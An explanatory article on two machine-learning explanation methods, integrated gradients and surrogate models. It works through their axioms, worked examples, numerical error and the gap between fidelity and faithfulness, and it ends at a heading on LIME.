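# Integrated Gradients and Surrogate Models: How They Explain Complex Models and Where They Fail

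## Explaining one prediction of a complex model

Integrated gradients and surrogate models are two techniques for explaining why a trained machine-learning model produced a particular output. Integrated gradients, introduced in Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), divides the output among the input features. It moves in small steps from a neutral reference input, such as a black image, to the real one, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. A surrogate model is a simple model, often a short weighted sum or a small decision tree, that an analyst fits to a complex model's outputs and interprets in its place. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced the best-known surrogate technique, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations).

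Researchers have since applied techniques of this kind to image classifiers, molecules, medical scans and large language models, but they don't agree on which techniques to believe. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the theory, shows what nine popular methods produce for a single photograph of a bird. The nine pictures differ markedly. If there is only one correct account of why the model answered "bird", most of the nine must be wrong, but researchers disagree about whether there is only one.

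### The model as a function

For this purpose, a model is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a score. Each number is a feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and years at the same address, and return the estimated probability that the applicant repays. An image classifier with a thousand labels returns a thousand scores, and an explanation deals with one of them at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues write the model as F and the input as x = (x1, ..., xn), where F(x) is a number between 0 and 1.

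A model computes its score from the features using parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest models, the parameters nearly explain the prediction. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so each product is that feature's contribution to the score. Practitioners routinely inspect these products when debugging linear models.

This no longer works in a deep network. Most of its weights multiply the results of earlier calculations rather than the features themselves, and the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of all the others. The weights are also the same for every input, so they cannot by themselves explain why one applicant was refused and her neighbour was not. Two different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, and training may produce either one by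 chance.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, according to the press release on its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It endorsed no particular technique, but integrated gradients and surrogates both address this kind of question by examining how a model's score would have differed if the input had been different.

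The Austrian dispute also involved secrecy, since the Court had to rule on trade secrets. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for a function that somebody owns and will not show. Publishing a function ends the secrecy but does not make it easier to comprehend.

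### What an explanation of this kind consists of

Integrated gradients and surrogate models are both post-hoc methods, which means they explain a finished model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can understand directly, which the survey *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls explanation by design.

Explanation methods usually give each feature an attribution, a number that measures its share in the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu. For images, software usually displays the attributions as a heat map over the picture.

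A feature's share in a prediction has to be a share of the difference between that prediction and another one. When we say that the headache contributed, we are comparing the patient with a similar one who has no headache. Sundararajan and colleagues make this comparison explicit by choosing a baseline, a reference input meant to represent the absence of any signal. They suggest a black image for pictures and, for text, zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word. Surrogate methods also need a way to represent absence, though they may not call it a baseline. LIME, for example, deletes words from a text or greys out patches of a picture.

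The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient for that pixel is 0.2. A single gradient describes only the effect of small changes around one input, so it can miss a feature that strongly affected the score between the baseline and that input. Integrated Gradients therefore uses gradients from many points between the two.

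Both techniques therefore give the model inputs it would never normally receive, such as half-darkened photographs and sentences with words missing. An input unlike anything in the training data is off-distribution, and the model's score for it may mean little. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, observe that models tend to generalise well to data that resemble the training set but usually do much worse when conditions change. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise a common test of explanations for this reason. The test scrambles the supposedly important pixels and measures how far the score falls, but the score may fall simply because the network has never seen such a picture. They concede that their own method also uses an unnatural input, since the all-zero input they recommend for text corresponds to no valid text, but they defend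 it by arguing that training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words towards zero.

### Gradients or outputs alone

The two techniques have different requirements. Integrated gradients needs the gradient, so the model's score must respond smoothly enough to changes in the input for the gradient to be informative, and the analyst normally needs access to the model itself, including its parameters. With that access, the method takes little computation, because each gradient calculation covers every feature at once, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 calculations were usually enough.

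A surrogate needs only the complex model's outputs. The analyst submits altered inputs, records the scores and fits the simple model to them. This works for any type of complex model, so the method is called model-agnostic. One example is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Its score moves in jumps and is flat in between, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients has nothing to add up. Ribeiro and colleagues could still explain forests of 1,000 trees by querying them on 5,000 altered copies of an input.

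It also matters for outsiders. *UNBOX* (2026), a recent method for auditing image classifiers, assumes an auditor who sees output probabilities but not the training data or the network's internal activity. A customer who buys predictions from a company over the internet often has that much access or less. Of the two techniques, such a customer can use only a surrogate model, because integrated gradients requires access to the network's gradients.

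### One prediction or the whole model

Explaining why a model rejected one applicant is a different problem from explaining how it treats applicants in general. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) calls the first outcome explanation and the second model explanation, though "local" and "global" are the more common terms. An integrated gradients attribution is local because it applies to one input and one baseline. A surrogate can be either, depending on whether the analyst fits the simple model over all inputs or only near one.

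Global and local explanations can disagree and both be correct. Income may be the most important feature across a bank's customers but make no difference for a man with a recent bankruptcy, whom the model would refuse at any salary. Ribeiro and colleagues note more generally that features important globally may be unimportant locally, and vice versa. They also distinguish two decisions that an explanation might support: whether to act on a particular prediction and whether to deploy the model.

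A single local explanation can occasionally show that a model should not be trusted. In one medical dataset, the patient's identification number turned out to correlate heavily with the diagnosis. An explanation that listed this number among the reasons for a prediction would expose the fault, which accuracy figures would hide. However, a sensible explanation for one patient does not guarantee that the prediction for the next will have a sensible basis.

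### Looking right, matching, and being right

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate green pasture with the label "cow", and it labels a photograph "cow" because of the pasture. A heat map that highlights the cow would be wrong about what the classifier used, but most people would accept it because it looks right.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for the two properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its answer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, defines faithfulness more exactly for heat maps, which should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

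The cow is invented, but real classifiers do behave like this. *UNBOX* reports an image classifier whose "daisy" score depended on the background vegetation rather than the shape of the flower. Heat maps also sometimes highlight animals that made almost no difference to the output. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) took a network that recognises scenes, such as a bamboo forest or a bedroom, and added to each photograph a patch that looked like a dog, adjusted so that the network's output stayed almost the same. For most of the methods they tested, including integrated gradients, that part of the picture received much higher attributions with the dog than without it in over 80% of cases. Plain gradients did better. Yang and Kim counted only positive attributions, so a patch whose positive and negative attributions cancel out would also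 count as an error. This partly defends the methods' arithmetic, but a heat map that highlights the dog could still mislead someone looking at it.

Pushing heat maps towards where people expect them does not make them faithful either. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compared two networks that classify brain tumours, one of them trained to keep its heat maps consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. The maps came from Grad-CAM, a relative of integrated gradients. With this training, the brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, compared with 27% without it. Of three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The experiment covers a single dataset and a single type of network, and the faithfulness tests have problems of their own.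 Still, earlier work had shown that the type of tumour in these scans can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, so a map centred on the tumour could well be the less faithful one.

So nobody can check faithfulness by eye. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. An odd-looking map may be an accurate picture of an odd model, and a reader who rejected it on sight would lose the information the method was meant to provide.

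A different confusion arises with surrogates, whose fidelity is easy to mistake for faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's predictions match the complex model's on a stated set of inputs, which an analyst can measure. The terminology adds to the confusion. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a short survey, defines faithfulness as agreement between the two models' predictions, and Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the input.

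Rudin illustrates the gap between fidelity and faithfulness with a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such a model might use age and criminal history but not race. Since both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate that predicts from race could agree with the original fairly well. Its fidelity would be high, but its explanation ("because they are black") would be false. In the extreme case, two columns are identical in every row of the data. A model that uses only the first and a surrogate that uses only the second would disagree only on an input where the columns differ. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption in much of the literature, and Rudin's example is a counterexample to it.

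### A case small enough to do by hand

So far the difficulty has been that nobody knows what the complex model does. There is a further difficulty that survives even complete knowledge, and a very small function brings it out:

f(x1, x2) = min(x1, x2)

The output is whichever input is smaller. One can think of x1 as left shoes, x2 as right shoes and the output as complete pairs. The input is (1, 3), one left shoe and three right ones, and the baseline is (0, 0), an empty shelf. Sundararajan and colleagues use this case to compare their method with a rival. Setting each feature either to its baseline value ("off") or to its real value ("on") gives four combinations:

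| x1 | x2 | min(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 0 |
| 1 (on) | 0 (off) | 0 |
| 0 (off) | 3 (on) | 0 |
| 1 (on) | 3 (on) | 1 |

From baseline to input the output rises by 1. How much of that 1 belongs to x1, and how much to x2?

The obvious procedures fail. Switching on either feature alone from the baseline changes nothing, so the two shares sum to 0. Switching off either feature alone from the real input loses the whole pair, so the shares sum to 2. Intuition doesn't settle the question either. The left shoe was scarce, and a second left shoe would have made a second pair while a fourth right shoe would not, so perhaps the left shoe deserves the credit. But a left shoe without a right shoe is not a pair, and the two features are interchangeable in the table. We already know f fully, so more data or a better look inside the model would not help. Somebody has to choose a rule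 for dividing the credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues state, as axioms, the properties that any fair division of a prediction among its input features must have, and derive the attributions from them. Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the complex model near the input with a model that people can read, and use that model to explain the prediction. When the stakes are high, Rudin recommends using a model that needs no second procedure to explain it, instead of either method.

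## Integrated gradients: attribution derived from axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who invented integrated gradients, tried to show by experiment that it worked before they turned to axioms. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) compared it with plain gradients on an image classifier. For each method, they blacked out the 5,000 pixels with the highest attributions, about a tenth of each picture, and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. Over 150 photographs, it fell further with the pixels chosen by integrated gradients. They also used 100 photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object, and on 82 of them integrated gradients placed a larger share of its attribution inside the box than plain gradients did.

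They doubted both results. The blacked-out photographs were unlike the images the network was trained on, and using the boxes meant assuming that the network relies on the object. But in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution fell on the leaf, which may have contributed to the prediction.

Sundararajan and colleagues generalized such doubts in their 2017 paper. When an attribution looks wrong, the method may be at fault, the model may depend on something odd, or the test may have used off-distribution inputs. An experiment measures their combined effect, so Sundararajan and colleagues started from axioms and looked for a method that satisfies them. Eight years later, Deng and colleagues take a similar view of the experiments, since different tests often lead to very different conclusions and none is generally accepted. With an axiom, one small counterexample can rule out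 a method without any trained network. But people must first accept the axiom, and of the two main ones, sensitivity is harder to dispute than implementation invariance.

### Saturation and the sensitivity axiom

The counterexample to plain gradients uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a component of most of the networks in this literature. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues build a network with a single feature from it:

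f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises steadily to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for all larger x. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output has risen by 1, and x must be responsible because it is the only feature. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero, and the plain gradient attributes none of that increase to x.

The sensitivity axiom forbids this. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom requires zero attribution for any feature the function does not depend on.

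The flat region is an example of saturation, which is common in real networks. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues raised the brightness of thirty random photographs from zero to normal. The classifier's score flattened out for every photograph, in most cases at about a fifth of normal brightness. They suggest that gradients for important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well. If so, an accurate network is no less likely to saturate than an inaccurate one.

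For example, the classifier labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but the plain gradient was largest to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. They distrust this kind of test elsewhere because a score can fall simply because the altered picture looks unnatural, but that is a less likely explanation for a score that holds steady.

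### Implementation invariance

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, whatever their internal structure. Implementation invariance requires that they also receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues test it on this pair:

Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x1 is below 1, and in that case neither is positive, so both networks return 0. At the input (3, 1) both return 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both return 0. Sundararajan and colleagues report these attributions for x1 and x2:

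| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation both work backwards from the output, dividing the score among the units of each layer until they reach the features. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value at the baseline. In network A, the number entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, with x1 contributing 3 and x2 contributing −1. The output rises by only half as much, from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions. In network B, the inner ReLU reduces the contribution of x1 to 2. The number entering the outer ReLU and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions at 2 and −1.

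Deng and colleagues describe DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as gradients with a substitute for the ordinary derivative at each nonlinear unit. DeepLIFT substitutes the change in the unit's output from its baseline value divided by the change in its input, and layer-wise relevance propagation substitutes the output divided by the input. Ordinary derivatives obey the chain rule, so multiplying them through the layers gives the gradient of the whole function, however the layers are arranged. Multiplying the substitutes may give different results for different arrangements of the same function.

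A critic could reply that the arrangement matters. If a faithful explanation has to reflect how the model reached its answer, then A and B may need different explanations, because they computed it differently. Integrated gradients cannot provide them, since it depends only on the function. The axiom is easier to defend when the question is how a different input would have changed the score, as in the Austrian credit dispute, because A and B give the same score for every input.

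The same pair of networks also shows that two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, violate sensitivity. In network A, with x1 fixed above 1, raising x2 from zero steadily lowers the output until it reaches 0. Yet both methods give x2 an attribution of zero for every input, because they discard negative signals on the way back through a ReLU.

### The formula and why the attributions add up

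Integrated gradients avoids saturation by using gradients from the whole path between the baseline and the input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α marks the position on the path. At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, at α = 1 the real input, and at α = 0.5 the point halfway between them. For a photograph and a black baseline, the halfway point is the photograph at half brightness. ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i at each point, and the integral averages it over the path. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the feature's total change from baseline to input. An attribution is therefore an average rate of change multiplied by an amount of change, just as distance is average speed multiplied by time. Economists use the same rule, called Aumann-Shapley, to divide the cost of a project among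 its participants.

For the saturated function, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. The feature changes by 2 along the path, so its attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

The attributions always add up to the change in the output, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

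The proof takes a few lines. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). All the features move at once as α grows. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

dg/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

We now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and each term of the sum on the right becomes the attribution of one feature.

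Completeness implies sensitivity. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for all the others, so that feature receives the whole difference in output. The proof allows isolated kinks, such as those of a ReLU, but not jumps, such as those of a random forest. The path also does not have to be straight. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) relies on the same theorem for paths that follow causal relations among the features.

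Completeness also gives attributions the same units as the score. In an example from the 2016 preprint, a language model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 as the next word after "the shareholders claimed more". Integrated gradients assigned 0.6609 to "more", 0.1890 to "claimed" and negative amounts to the other two words, for a total of 0.5322. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009.

We can now apply the formula to the shoe example, where the function was min(x1, x2), the input was one left shoe and three right ones, and the baseline was an empty shelf. At position α, the shelf holds α left shoes and 3α right ones. Left shoes are scarcer at every point on the way, so the gradient is always 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. The attributions are therefore 1 × 1 and 3 × 0, or (1, 0), which gives the left shoe all the credit. The gradients along the path distinguish the two features, which were interchangeable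 in the table of four combinations.

This settles the division only for someone who accepts the rule, which has some odd results. With 100 left shoes and 101 right ones, the left shoes receive all 100 units of credit, and if the numbers are reversed, the right shoes do. With 100 of each, the path runs along the kink of the function, where the gradient does not exist, so the formula is undefined. The result (1, 0) also doesn't show that a pair needs a right shoe. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that attributions cannot represent such interactions, giving the example of a molecule that binds to a site only if it has certain atoms and certain bonds together.

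### From the integral to a sum

For a deep network, software usually replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

The program needs only a loop. It builds the m intermediate inputs, asks the network for the gradient at each one, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the distance each feature travels. For the saturated function with m = 5, the loop gives:

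| Step k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.4 and the attribution is 0.8. With m = 25, twelve of the points lie below x = 1, and the attribution is 2 × 12/25 = 0.96. The exact value is 1.

The 2017 paper recommends using 20 to 300 steps, comparing the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′), and using more steps if the two differ. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this difference is exactly the numerical error summed over all features. The error for a single feature can be larger, because errors in different features can cancel.

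Adding a second feature to the saturated function produces such a case. Let the output be 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + ReLU(x2 − 1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2). x1 raises the output only on the first half of the path and x2 only on the second half, so the exact attributions are (1, 1). Approximating the integral with five steps gives (0.8, 1.2). The total is still correct at 2, but each attribution is off by a fifth.

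Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found much larger errors in practice. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, so the gradient is constant along each piece of the path, and finding all the pieces makes it possible to calculate the integral exactly. They did this for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and compared the exact attributions with sums that used enough steps to pass the completeness check. The mean errors for the three networks were about 24%, 25% and 45%.

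An approximation was sometimes accurate only by luck, with five steps giving an accurate result and four or six a very poor one. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also counted how many steps an approximation needed to come within 5% of the exact attributions and stay there as they added up to five more. The averages ranged from 137 to 278, depending on the network and on whether the sum used the left or the right end of each step, and excluded images that needed more than 1,000 steps. So the recommended range was adequate for most of these images, but its lower end was not, and a single successful check was weak evidence of accuracy.

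They recommend the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. It brought the averages down to between 92 and 223. On the saturated function with five steps, it gives exactly 1 because the kink happens to lie midway between two points. For each of their networks, though, it did worse than the simpler sums on some images.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) uses the steps more efficiently by placing points close together where the gradient changes quickly and further apart elsewhere. This helps because the error from each step grows with the square of its length and with how fast the gradient is changing there. Another option is to smooth the network by replacing ReLU with a rounded version. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows that this makes the sum converge faster for a one-layer network, although the attributions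 then describe the smoothed network.

No single number of steps suits every use. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that 128 steps were enough for AlexNet, an early image classifier, when compared with 300 steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) further divides the change in an image network's output among the routes through its layers. At eight steps, the error in the total was below 1% of the change. The list of the most important routes needed more steps to stabilize, and at 64 steps it overlapped by more than 90% with the list from 512 steps on the vast majority of images. At the high end, *XU-RS* (2026), a method for explaining uncertainty in a language model, used 512 steps for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of five more, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

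### Five networks in the 2017 paper

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to two image networks, two text networks and one chemistry network. The first image network was an object classifier whose mistakes they had already investigated in 2016, by comparing the gradients along the path for the wrong label with those for the right one. In one misclassified picture, the gradients highlighted a different object for each label, and both objects were present. In another, the network had labelled a cricket "mantis", and the cricket stood out for both labels. They considered the second mistake more serious because the network seemed to have confused the two insects rather than ranked two correct labels in the wrong order.

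The second image network grades diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. The attributions concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. They were negative inside a lesion and positive around its edge, so the researchers inferred that the network relies on the boundary. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by altering the edges of lesions and recording the score.

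One of the text networks sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. Words with high attributions included sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number. They also included the name "charles" as a cue for a yes-or-no answer, presumably because of an accident in the training questions. The other network translates English into German, and its attributions linked German words to the English words they translate, such as "und" to "and". Computing these attributions took between 100 and 1,000 steps, well beyond the usual range.

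The chemistry network gave the most informative result. It predicts whether a molecule will be active against a target, such as a protein, and so whether it might be worth testing as a drug. Its features describe the type of each atom and, for each pair of atoms, the bond between them or their distance apart. With a baseline of zeros, the path passes through impossible molecules whose atoms are, say, three-tenths carbon. Sundararajan and colleagues argue in the preprint, which has the fuller account, that these inputs should not be unusual for the network, because its operations treat every feature as a continuous number and all the values lie between zero and one.

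They first examined a version of the network with two convolution layers, which combine information about each atom and its neighbours. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. The researchers showed attributions for 100 active molecules to a few chemists, who immediately recognised structures such as aromatic rings.

Then they tried a version with only one convolution layer. In the same molecule, the carbon atoms at positions 2, 3, 14, 15 and 16 all received an attribution of exactly 0.0043. This was suspicious because the atoms have different neighbours. For example, carbon 3 is bonded to an oxygen atom and carbon 2 is not, a difference a chemist would expect to matter.

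The researchers traced the equal numbers to the architecture. Its single convolution layer did not fully combine the information about atoms and pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind contributed identically to the prediction, whatever they were bonded to. Networks with two or more such layers do not have this limitation.

The faulty network still predicted well, so its accuracy did not reveal the fault. The researchers suggest that an atom's type and bonds already reveal much about its neighbours. For instance, a double bond from a carbon atom always led to another carbon or an oxygen. If so, a much simpler model that treats a molecule as a bag of atoms could have predicted equally well.

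This is better evidence than the retinal images provide, because the explanation led to a claim about the network that the researchers could confirm from its design. But it does not show that integrated gradients was necessary. If two atoms with the same features contribute identically to the output, their plain gradients must also be equal, so a chemist comparing those gradients would have found the same coincidence.

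## Surrogate models: a simple model fitted to a complex one

Researchers were fitting readable models to neural networks two decades before integrated gradients appeared. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a global surrogate, a single decision tree that represents the whole network. A decision tree is a series of tests on the features, such as whether a patient's blood pressure exceeds some value, and each route through the tests ends in a class.

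### Growing a tree from a network's answers

An ordinary tree-growing algorithm learns from training examples and their true classes. TREPAN uses the classes that the network predicts, so the tree approximates the network, including its mistakes.

The network can also label new inputs, so TREPAN can avoid running short of examples as it builds the tree. An ordinary algorithm may have to choose the tests near the bottom of a tree from a handful of examples, because each test divides the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the earlier tests on the same branch and uses the network to classify them. It draws each feature's value separately, following that feature's distribution in the training data. Craven and Shavlik set it to use at least 1,000 inputs, real and artificial together, to choose each test.

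TREPAN extends the tree first at the point where this could improve the match with the network most. It scores each unfinished point n as

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the fraction of those inputs for which the tree already predicts the same class as the network. If 20% of inputs reach a point and the tree disagrees with the network on 30% of them, the point scores 0.06. It comes before a point that 5% of inputs reach and where the tree disagrees with the network on half of them, which scores 0.025.

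A single test may combine several conditions, such as "at least two of fever, cough and headache", where a tree that tests one symptom at a time would need several tests. TREPAN ends a branch when it is very likely that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it belong to one class. The analyst can also limit the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 tests.

They tested the algorithm on four datasets: one on heart disease, one on votes in the US Congress and two on recognising functional regions in DNA. They compared its trees with those that C4.5, a standard algorithm, grew directly from the training data. Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity is the percentage on which the tree and the network agree.

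| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every dataset, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also small, with about 9 to 12 tests on average. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 tests, while TREPAN's had 10, which contained 36 conditions in total.

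Some of the agreement between the network and the tree follows from their accuracy alone. On protein-coding DNA, the network was wrong on 5.9% of the test examples and the tree on 8.6%. Even if they had never erred on the same example, they would have agreed on 85.5% of them, which makes the fidelity of 92.4% less impressive. On heart disease, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 66.3%, so the observed 94.1% is much better evidence that the tree had captured the network's particular behavior.

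### Measuring fidelity

For a model that assigns classes, fidelity is usually the percentage that Craven and Shavlik used. It can mislead when one class is rare. If a bank's model refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves every applicant has a fidelity of 95% but explains none of the refusals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes a version that calculates fidelity separately for each class.

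A surrogate can also match the complex model well on average but poorly for some groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared the fidelity of global surrogates across subgroups, using small decision trees and additive models, which add up one curve per feature. The gaps ranged from 0 to 13.5%. A regulator who read only the overall figure could therefore rely on an explanation that was noticeably less accurate for a group the regulator was meant to protect.

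When the output is a number, such as a probability or a price, analysts often use R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

f is the complex model, g is the surrogate, and f̄ is the complex model's average output over the inputs in the sum. R² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output exactly and 0 if it does no better than always returning the average. It can be negative if the surrogate does worse than that.

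Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the model, not how accurately it predicts real outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate that matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. A linear model fitted directly to the real costs reached 0.78. The surrogate captured most of the variation in the network's predictions, but the small part it missed contained much of what made the network more accurate than a linear model. Eshbaugh gives no margins of error for these figures, so their exact values are uncertain.

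High fidelity can also require a surrogate too long to grasp quickly. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had the language model GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. Astra had access only to the models' predictions. Its surrogates added up effects of single features, changes of slope beyond a threshold, and products of two features. They had an average R² of 0.976 but a median of 128 terms. A surrogate fitted by an analyst had 42 terms and an average R² of 0.959. Liu and Yang conclude that a clinician could test the longer description but not take it in at a glance.

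They also checked whether the models had learned anything true. Eight of the 32 models had no deliberately planted flaw, and from these Astra flagged 601 relationships as unexpected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Much of what a surrogate describes accurately may be noise that the complex model learned from its training data.

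### Matching outputs with different features

According to *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018), analysts who read a surrogate tree assume that features appearing high up and often in it are important in the complex model. But a surrogate can instead rely on features correlated with the ones the complex model uses, as Rudin's example of the released prisoners showed. This can happen in a tree because the algorithm picks whichever test best predicts the model's output.

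Suppose a hospital's model flags a patient when at least two of three laboratory results are abnormal. Each result is abnormal in half of the patients, independently of the others. The records also list each patient's ward, which the model ignores but which matches its answer for 90% of patients. A surrogate tree limited to one test on one feature will use the ward, because testing any one laboratory result would match the model for only 75% of patients. The surrogate with the higher fidelity therefore explains the model's answers by a feature the model doesn't use.

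TREPAN offers some protection here. Its combined tests can express "at least two of three" exactly, and it draws the features of its artificial patients separately, so their wards are unrelated to their laboratory results and would match the model's answer only half the time. But TREPAN also uses real examples. The heart-disease dataset had 303 patients, so most of the 1,000 inputs used to choose the first test must have been artificial. With 20,000 DNA examples, the algorithm may have needed no artificial ones at that stage. Artificial patients can also be off-distribution, because separately drawn features can form combinations that never occur in reality.

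More recent work has also found that a surrogate can predict a model's outputs accurately without showing how the model produces them. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) reports that surrogates of different types, such as ensembles of trees and kernel methods, can be equally accurate while relying on completely different features. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines researchers' use of open language models to explain closed ones. It found that neither closely matching predictions nor matching internal mechanisms implied matching attributions.

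A surrogate that matched the complex model on every possible input would not have this problem, since two models that always give the same output must depend on the same features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a random forest or similar ensemble into the smallest single tree that computes the same function. However, that tree may still be far too large to read. Even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

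### LIME, step by step

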